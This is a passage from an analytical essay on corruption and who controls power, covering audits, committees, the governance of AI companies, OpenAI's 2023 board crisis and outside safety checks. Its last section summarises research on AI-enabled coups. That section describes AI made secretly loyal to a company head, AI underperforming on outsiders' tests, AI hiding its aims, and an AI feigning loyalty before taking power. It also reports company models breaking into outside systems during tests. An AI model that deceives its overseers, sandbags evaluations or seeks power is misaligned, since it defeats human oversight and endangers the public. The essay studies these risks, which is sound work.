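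Screening candidates by their backgrounds looks much less promising. Avis and colleagues estimate that requiring mayors to have a college degree would reduce corruption by about 1%, and requiring white-collar work experience by about 3%. But education and work experience are poor measures of character, and a test of honesty might reduce corruption more.

Mayors could only guess how likely an audit was, because the government held as many as seven audit lotteries in some years and only one in others. They seem to have learned from audits nearby. In towns with an AM radio station, each additional audit of a neighbouring town reduced corruption by about 7.5%, but in towns without local media it had no detectable effect. According to a local activist's blog, the mayor of São Bento left town in a small plane when the radio reported that police had arrested the mayor of neighbouring Satubinha.

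Even with audits, punishment is far from certain. A mayor's chance of being audited during a four-year term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Avis and colleagues estimate that for a typical mayor, an audit raised the chance of legal action only from 9.8% to about 12%. At those odds, the mayor who could steal $50,000 would do so in either term. Their model also suggests that raising the chance of an audit by 10 percentage points would cut corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors.

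Random timing may be important. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil, where politicians could not anticipate audits, with Puerto Rico, where they could. In Puerto Rico, audits published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the improvement later disappeared.

Even when an audit is certain, much of the corruption remains. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what the village claimed to have spent. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that went missing by 8 percentage points, or about 30%. One explanation, which Avis and colleagues attribute to Olken, is that the audits mostly uncovered bad management, which is harder to punish than theft.

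Olken also tried getting more villagers to help monitor the projects, but this had little effect on average. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. That makes sense if villagers check their own pay but leave it to others to check the materials.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that participation worked well in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They think villagers made less effort when they expected the government to do the checking. If so, two kinds of oversight can achieve less together than their separate effects would suggest.

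### Who gets the blame

Punishment deters an official only if it falls on her. The main objection to committees on grounds of accountability is that when several people share an office, each can say the others were responsible for what it did, whereas everybody knows whom to blame when one person holds it.

Political scientists use the term "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can tell who is responsible for a policy. For example, voters know whom to punish when one party governs alone, while the parties in a coalition can blame one another. *Clarity of Responsibility and Corruption* (Tavits 2007) found less corruption in countries whose institutions made responsibility clearer. *Clarity of Responsibility, Accountability, and Corruption*, by Tavits and Leslie Schwindt-Bayer, later found the same pattern by comparing countries over time, using measures of perceived corruption.

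These comparisons are limited evidence against committees. A party that governs alone contains many people, so having many people in power does not by itself make responsibility unclear, as long as voters can hold the whole group responsible. Countries with clear responsibility may also differ in other ways that reduce corruption, and people may perceive less corruption where they trust the government more.

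The effect of sharing blame also depends on how members share the gains. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an abuse, and each person punished loses $350,000.

| Who holds power and who pays | Gain for each person | Average loss for each person | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who takes $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Five members split $50,000, and one of them takes the blame at random | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
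| Five members take $50,000 each, and one of them takes the blame at random | $50,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Five members split $50,000, and all of them take the blame | $10,000 | $70,000 | No |

If committee members have to split a fixed sum, dividing the blame does no harm, because each member's gain shrinks as fast as the expected punishment. Dividing the blame is dangerous when an abuse benefits every member in full, such as letting each of them hire relatives.

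If every guilty member faces the full penalty, a committee is much easier to deter than one person. A prize of $200,000 would tempt one person who expected to lose $70,000 on average in penalties. Split among just the three members needed for a majority, it would give each about $67,000, slightly less than each would expect to lose.

However, punishing the whole committee gives its honest members little reason to resist. A member who expects to lose $350,000 whether or not she supports a theft may as well take her share. The remedy is to record each member's vote and punish only those who voted for the abuse, or who knew about it and kept quiet. A member then has a reason to vote no and to make sure people know she did.

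But recorded votes make a committee cheaper to bribe, as in Dal Bó's model. One compromise would be to keep a sealed record that only a court can open during an investigation. A member then couldn't prove to a briber how he had voted, but couldn't count on permanent secrecy either. This depends on the court being independent of both the committee and the briber.

Individual liability also won't help much if the crime is hard to attribute to a vote. A committee might approve a reasonable contract that its chairman then steers to a friend. Investigators have to find out who did what after the vote, which is easier if one named person is responsible for carrying out each decision.

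### Two bodies instead of one

Madison wanted to divide power among departments with rival interests, although the need for clear responsibility might seem to favour putting it all in one place. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) modelled this idea formally and concluded that an executive and a legislature restrain each other if their interests conflict and policy needs the consent of both. In a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they warned that a badly designed division of power can leave voters worse off than no division.

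A much simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose a ruler could take 100 from the treasury in any year, and voters will remove him if he takes more than they are willing to tolerate. He values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, so taking an amount *r* every year is worth 5*r* to him in total. If voters tolerate less than 20 a year, he does better by taking 100 at once and losing office. The best they can do is let him take 20 a year. (If he also expected to lose 50 in fines for taking everything, they could hold him to 10.)

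Suppose two bodies can each draw money from the same treasury without the other's permission. Either could take everything the other leaves. If each normally takes *r* a year, staying in office is worth 5*r* to it, and grabbing the rest is worth 100 − *r*. Voters therefore have to let each body take almost 17 a year, or 33 in total. With five bodies, the total would be 56. Economists call this a "common pool" problem, since everyone with access to a shared fund has a reason to take money before the others do.

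Requiring both bodies to agree removes this problem but does not make them honest. If they can take 100 together and split it, voters must let each body take 10 a year to deter them, which brings the total back to 20. The same is true of a single committee whose members must act together. If five members could each get 20 by emptying the treasury, each must receive 4 a year, again 20 in total. However many members the committee has, voters lose as much as they would to one ruler.

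The result changes if the legislature must approve all spending but can't share in what the executive steals. Its members then gain nothing by approving a theft and could lose their seats for it. As long as the executive can't bribe them, the amount stolen should fall close to zero.

Adding members to a committee and creating a second body are therefore different safeguards. Adding members may make it less likely that enough of them are willing to steal, as the earlier voting calculations showed, but only if some of them are honest. In the treasury example, where everyone is selfish, adding members achieves nothing, while a second body with the right interests prevents most of the theft. A committee whose members each control a separate budget is more like several bodies drawing on one treasury, and may be worse than a single ruler.

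Two formally separate bodies don't necessarily have conflicting interests. If the same party controls both, the members of one may depend on the leaders of the other for their careers. In *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), Persson and colleagues applied similar reasoning to different kinds of democracy. Their model predicts more waste and higher taxes in parliamentary systems, where a stable majority in the legislature supports the government, than in presidential systems, where powers are more clearly separated.

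This need not conflict with Tavits's finding that clear responsibility reduces corruption, because responsibility can be clear even when power is divided. A parliamentary majority is easy to blame, but if every measure needs the consent of two separate bodies, voters can hold both responsible for whatever passes. Voters have more trouble knowing whom to blame when nothing passes, so divided power may protect people better against theft than against neglect.

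### When the overseers are corrupt

An auditor who discovers a theft can take a bribe to keep quiet. If her report would cost a mayor $350,000, he should be willing to pay her almost that much to suppress it. Doubling the penalties for theft would double the bribe he is willing to pay. Harsher penalties can therefore corrupt auditors instead of deterring mayors, unless the auditors also have more to lose.

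Brazil took several precautions against this. Avis and colleagues explain that the agency hired auditors through a competitive examination, paid them well and sent them out in teams of 10 to 15. Headquarters chose at random which projects they would inspect, so an auditor could not agree to inspect others instead. The reports went to prosecutors, the police and the courts, and the agency published them online, so bribing one official would rarely be enough to suppress a report.

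These precautions seem to have worked reasonably well. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that first-term mayors from the president's or the state governor's party received unusually favourable reports. Programme officials also told them that no auditor had ever been caught taking a bribe, but that is weaker evidence, because auditors could have taken bribes without being caught.

It is less clear what happens when the mayor's party controls the local council that is supposed to check him. Ferraz and Finan found that the gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors disappeared when the mayor's party held 55% of the seats. They suggest that first-term mayors in such towns were confident of re-election and so stole as freely as if it were their last term. However, their estimates show hardly any change among first-term mayors as the party's share of seats grew. The gap closed because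 second-term mayors with more allies on the council were less corrupt, although one would expect them to steal more. Perhaps they had less need to buy support, or perhaps popular mayors were more honest.

Several overseers can help, provided any one of them can expose an abuse without the others' permission. If a ruler has an independent 40% chance of corrupting each of three overseers, he will corrupt all three only 6.4% of the time. Montesinos faced this problem with Peru's television channels, any of which could expose him. So it makes sense to require many votes to use power but let any one person report its abuse.

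That protection disappears if the ruler appoints all three overseers or can dismiss them, because he can probably control them all in the same way. The same applies to an outside evaluator whom an AI company hires and can replace. Even honest overseers may check less carefully if each expects another to do the work, as the Indonesian villagers apparently did. Each therefore needs a part of the accounts that nobody else will check.

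## Boards, trusts and founders in control of AI companies

Some of the leading AI companies answer to one man who holds most of the votes, while others answer to a board, a trust or a group of founders. None of the companies chose these people by lot, and most of those with real control founded an AI company or rose to the top of one. Comparing an individual with a committee here therefore mainly means comparing one power-seeker with several.

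| Company | Who chooses its directors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which also chooses its own new members |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of the seven. The co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on the other three. |
| Google DeepMind | It belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 60% of the votes |
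| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent company, SpaceX |

### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Zuckerberg controls Meta through super-voting shares, although his ownership stake is much smaller than his share of the votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Meta has a board, but he chairs it and could replace any directors who turned against him. In late October 2026, plaintiffs in Delaware challenged a plan to preserve his control, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

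Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. It gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, which Musk also controlled, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Musk was on both sides of each deal. The terms may have been fair, but nobody independent of him had the power to refuse them. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk.

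Google DeepMind is harder to classify. Neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of Alphabet's votes, and they leave most decisions to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has no special voting rights. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more legal independence after Google bought the company in 2014, and in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had refused.

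### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a business to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in charge. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the board's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

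OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must balance a public purpose against investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the stock, slightly less than Microsoft. But it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's own board, which no outsider elects, consists of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and seven independent directors.

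On paper, the Foundation has a lot of power over OpenAI. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, and because of them the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, calls the outcome much better than the original plan. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests, and the Foundation can stop the release of a model. Under OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation keeps control of the company for as long as it holds a special class of stock.

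However, the Foundation may be reluctant to use these powers. At the time of the restructuring, most of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would often be reviewing their own decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is a counterexample, but he returned within five days.

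The agreements could also change. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides control between two groups, one of which is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion of how much influence the trust really has that its appointees became a majority of the board in April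 2026.

The second group, the founders, had no special share in the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to The Legal 500. A later draft added a single share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders and no expiry date. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The arrangement took effect when the company listed on 19 November 2026.

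The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Any four of them, owning perhaps 6%, can win an ordinary shareholder vote, but they can't use the share to choose the trust's four directors. If the founders can't agree, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's. This default is fairly safe because the other shareholders then decide, rather than any single founder.

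The trust's directors and the founders restrain each other to some extent. In Delaware, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so neither group could push one through alone. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But the trust's four directors could dismiss him by outvoting the other three.

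Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less impressed by the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Fortune reported that before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Under both arrangements, the trust's power depends on people it is meant to restrain.

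The founders also own shares that were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $21 billion each, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The trustees have no such stake, which should make them harder to tempt. But the trustees have no engineers or customers, and if the founders left together, much of the company might follow.

The trust should matter more once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board. Until then, the trust's power exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules, so the company can put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

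### The 2017 dispute over who would control OpenAI

By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They discussed starting a company but could not agree on who would control it. Their emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's response, contain an unusually frank argument about whether one person should control very powerful AI.

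In 2017 Musk was OpenAI's main donor, and he wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. That September he proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors and that the other founders fill three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He hoped the board would grow to 12 members, or perhaps 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

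In effect, Musk proposed to start with sole control and later become one member of a committee. But with four of the seven seats, he would have decided when to give up that control, and the others would have had no way to make him do it.

On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He said the proposal could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Musk had denied wanting this, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to Musk. The founders had worried that Hassabis might use DeepMind to create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever thought it would be foolish to respond by letting Musk create one if he chose to.

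This argument holds even if Musk was very unlikely to become a dictator, because there was no need to take the risk if another structure could avoid it. Sutskever had doubts about Altman as well. He asked why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. In early 2018 he suggested making OpenAI part of Tesla, and the others refused, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left the board soon afterwards, having given $38 million. A year later, OpenAI set up a business without him.

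The people who refused to give Musk sole control cared about personal gain themselves. In private notes that came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This would not have troubled Madison, who expected self-interested rivals to restrain one another. The other founders did stop Musk, but they didn't settle how anyone would restrain Altman, who became chief executive in 2019.

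Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

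### Why OpenAI's board couldn't remove Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of the three outsiders had shares in OpenAI. Dismissing Altman took four votes, and since he and Brockman would oppose it, all four of the other members had to vote for it.

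1. On Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. Brockman resigned that evening.
2. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, took his side, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
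3. A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft and that their colleagues could join them.
4. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
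5. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

A majority of the board could legally dismiss the chief executive or any director, and neither the investors nor the employees had a vote. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, nobody could legally force the other three directors out.

But the board couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal threatened that deal. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, much of it in computing power, and OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have hired the staff and continued much of their work. If the directors had refused to give in, they might have kept control of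 OpenAI but lost almost all its employees.

Their formal powers still gave them some leverage in the negotiations. Altman had to accept an investigation and stay off the new board at first. He rejoined it in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed his removal and found that his conduct had not required it. The firm also concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had removed him because of a breakdown of trust, rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

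Toner has argued that the board did its job. In May 2024 she said that Altman had withheld information from the directors and misled them for years. For example, she said he had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. On this reading, a committee found that its chief executive was escaping its control and tried to stop him, but people with money at stake prevented it from doing so.

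Others think the board made a serious mistake and the staff corrected it. The directors gave employees almost no reason to accept the decision. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, but in 2025 he testified that much of his evidence had come from Murati and that he had not checked it with all the people involved. He also said the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced. If a committee removes a leader for poor reasons, a revolt by almost all his staff looks more like a healthy check than a coup.

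Both readings can be partly right. Employees can sincerely admire their leader and also want to sell their shares. The directors may have had good reason to distrust Altman but a poor plan for removing him. In 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues won over the Central Committee before they confronted him. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement and had no support among the staff, though they could hardly have canvassed 770 people without warning Altman.

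The failure illustrates the conflict between Plato's safeguard and Madison's. The outside directors had little to gain from power, and for the same reason they had few means of defending it. The board had legal authority over Altman, but it might have lost its other assets if he left. To be able to dismiss a chief executive, a committee probably needs a successor whom the staff will accept and computing power that a partner can't withhold.

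In the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, according to Fortune (2025), though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until an independent panel verifies that AGI has been achieved, whichever comes first. OpenAI's board is therefore less dependent on one partner than it was in 2023, but it still depends on the staff.

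### Are companies under one person's control less safe?

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on AI development, asks independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* used the US grade point average scale.

| Company | Score | Grade | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ | Shared |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ | Shared |
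| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C | Shared |
| xAI | 1.17 | D | One person |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | D | Shared |
| Meta | 1.10 | D | One person |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D | One person |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D− | Shared |

The three companies under one person's control averaged 1.10 for safety, and the other five averaged 1.83. But if control had nothing to do with safety, three companies picked at random from the eight would rank this low or lower about 20% of the time. The pattern looks neater without the three Chinese companies, because the two remaining companies under one person's control, xAI and Meta, rank at the bottom of the five, but chance alone would produce that 10% of the time.

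The Chinese companies also cast doubt on the explanation. All three scored low, whether or not one person controlled them, and Alibaba, where a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors, scored lowest. A company's home country seems to matter at least as much as how many people run it.

Even the classification is open to dispute. OpenAI is classed as having shared control because its directors can dismiss Altman, but anyone who thinks the events of 2023 left him in charge in practice would class it as controlled by one person. Because OpenAI is near the top of the table, that change would make the pattern much weaker.

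Other differences between the companies could explain the scores. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and people with such concerns may take more precautions and also set up a trust to restrain themselves. xAI started late and had to catch up. Meta released powerful models for anyone to download and modify, which makes some precautions impossible. People who insist on keeping sole control may also be unusually willing to take risks, in which case a committee of such people would behave no better.

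The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so it rewards openness as well as safety. Because it counts legal structure as part of good governance, companies with structures like Anthropic's gain points for the very feature being tested.

Events in 2026 are inconclusive. In January, regulators in several countries investigated xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people, including children. But Anthropic, which had the best score, also had serious failures despite its shared control. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

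Anthropic also weakened one of its main promises when it dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes this decision in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also complains about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the break-ins on the configuration of the tests rather than on the models' goals, which it later partly took back. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company has done for safety, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. A poor safety decision isn't necessarily corrupt, but people who wanted more power for themselves would also have reason to drop such a commitment.

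A better argument for shared control, which doesn't depend on these scores, is that one person's judgement is likely to vary more than a group's, and one reckless company can do damage that several careful ones can't prevent. In the earlier example of five laboratories deciding separately, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead was 67%. If each laboratory instead needed the approval of a majority of five people, each as likely to be wrong as a single decision-maker, the chance would fall to 26%, provided that their mistakes were independent.

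One argument for individual control is that if every AI company is heading for disaster, the world needs extreme decisions. A frightened owner can stop his company overnight, while a committee waits for better evidence. But the other companies may carry on.

### What outsiders can check

Several new outside checks appeared or took effect in 2026. The companies promised some of them voluntarily, while state legislatures imposed others.

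| Check | Binding? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Access for outsiders to check safety practices and report incidents |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
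| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes his proposal. He committed Anthropic to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. This addresses a weakness, because an auditor who sees only finished reports can miss what staff know. But the evaluators can only report problems, not stop a release.

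Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as keeping this promise but ruling out slowing down alone. Amodei's proposal also called for companies to coordinate their pace, which Anthropic will do only if the rest of the industry does too.

The evaluators' independence is already disputed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's work, and in October 2026 it questioned the methods behind one of the company's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. Protos reported a writer's claim, which it had not checked, that METR depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a philanthropist whose foundation owns Anthropic shares. METR says it refuses funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and Moskovitz says he gains nothing personally from the shares. METR's criticism of the risk report is slight evidence of its independence, but an evaluator's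 supporters still shouldn't profit from a favourable evaluation.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Five days later he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

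A board committee can be only as independent as the board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, KSL reports. The trust chose Narasimhan as a director, so he doesn't owe his seat to the founders. At Meta or SpaceX, a similar committee would answer to the person who can replace its members. Fan and Nguyen, in a law review article on AI start-ups, propose changing corporate law to require such a committee. That would make the committee harder to abolish, but the person in control could still replace its members.

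California's SB 53 is legally binding, but it focuses on disclosure. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft also required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. Companies must say how they use outside evaluators, but they may choose the evaluators themselves.

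California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine can hardly deter a company from anything profitable, and the law probably works mainly by giving employees, investors and journalists something to hold against a company that breaks its word. WXXI News reported that New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to largely follow California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

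These laws may not last. A draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz doubts that the bill would be better than passing nothing. Calvin thinks it would make it very hard for the federal government to block a company from developing or releasing a dangerous system.

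## Small groups in control of superintelligent AI

OpenAI's directors took Altman back in 2023 because the staff threatened to leave and the directors couldn't run the company without them. If AI had been doing the staff's work, that threat would have had no effect, and whoever controlled the AI would have won the dispute. Prosecutors, auditors and rebellious generals also rely on people who can refuse to obey a ruler. Intent-aligned AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this check on rulers.

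### When nobody else has to agree

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that superintelligent AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published the paper.

Needing accomplices makes a plot harder to keep secret. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a plot needed 100 people, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, it would stay secret less than 1% of the time. If AI could do the work of all but three of them, it would stay secret 86% of the time.

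In an ordinary government, committee members are a few of the thousands of people who might object to an abuse. If AI replaces the others, the members may be the only people left whose refusal matters. On the same figures, a plot that needs all seven members of a committee stays secret 70% of the time, which is far from safe. Even if a member raises the alarm, it helps only if someone outside the committee can still act on it.

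The most direct route to a coup is AI that openly obeys one person. Armies will be cautious about replacing soldiers with robots, but they may hurry if they fear a rival. They might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when they conflict. A coup wouldn't need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

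AI could also be loyal to someone in secret. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company might arrange this:

1. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys him.
2. He orders it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors.
4. Governments and armies test the later systems, find nothing wrong and start using them.
5. He gives the order to take over.

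The tests might fail because the company's AI is much more capable than anything the testers have. Researchers have already trained AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect.

A few people could keep the best AI to themselves. Rising costs may leave only one or two companies able to build it, and once AI does the research, most employees will no longer need access. Forethought expects such AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so a lead of a few months could be an enormous advantage. The people who controlled the AI could order it to do badly on outsiders' tests, so nobody else would know how capable it was.

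Forethought illustrates these dangers with a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, who runs an American government project. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, so he has his AI make all later systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House. He may never have wanted to rule but, like Plato's reluctant rulers, he acts because he fears what someone else will do. Choosing people without ambition does not remove that motive.

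A plotter could also be wrong about whom the AI serves. If it only pretends to be loyal, it may help him take power and then take it from him. One reply in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion, points out that he would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and would have few people left to monitor it.

### Rule without end

A group that took power this way might be very hard to remove. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives several reasons why governments have fallen in the past: foreign powers intervened, rulers died, new technology changed what people valued, and supporters rebelled or let others do so. Old age may matter less than one would expect. Forethought cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he didn't age. Other people seem to be the greater threat, and a ruler who replaced his supporters with loyal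 AI would no longer have to fear losing their support.

AI could also keep an institution faithful to its founders' goals. The founders could store a detailed record of their goals, or an AI that understood those goals, in many places. When a hard question came up, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, which would have had no time to change, and follow the majority's answer. This method applies the jury theorem to copies of an AI, and it fails if every copy makes the same mistake.

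Forethought thinks such an institution could last for millions of years if people learn to align AI reliably and most of the world's military and economic powers set it up, but does not claim that this is likely. The institution need not preserve one ruler's wishes. A committee could design it to resist every change except those that come from elections or moral reflection, so that voters could always remove it.

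Rivals could also build AI to enforce a compromise between them. Members of past ruling committees had no way to make binding promises, and many died as a result. But binding promises could make a committee less safe. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, mutual distrust keeps a committee of three together. If AI could enforce a deal, two members could expel the third and share power in peace. To prevent this, the whole committee would have to make a binding agreement before any smaller group could.

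### What a committee could add

A committee brings more people's values to a decision, and its choices should be less extreme than one person's. If 5% of people would do something terrible with absolute power, giving it to one person picked at random carries a 5% risk. The chance that such people would form a majority on a randomly picked committee of seven is about 0.02%.

However, the committee has a 30% chance of including at least one of them. If that member is also the one most likely to push the others aside, the committee is safer than a single random person only if his chance of taking over is below about one in six. Stalin's and Xi's colleagues failed to prevent such a takeover. The safety of a committee in control of superintelligent AI therefore depends heavily on whether anything stops one member from taking the AI for himself.

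Members can also bargain. Superintelligent AI might create so much wealth that a member who cares about the public could ask for everyone to live well, and colleagues who don't care either way would lose almost nothing by agreeing. If one person in five is completely indifferent to strangers, there is a 20% chance that a single ruler will be indifferent, but only about a 1 in 78,000 chance that all seven members of a committee will be.

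Bargaining among members is dangerous because a cruel member can bargain too. If a committee of seven divides the world equally and each member governs his part as he likes, one cruel member will rule a seventh of the world. The members would do better to divide the wealth but decide together how anyone may treat other people.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

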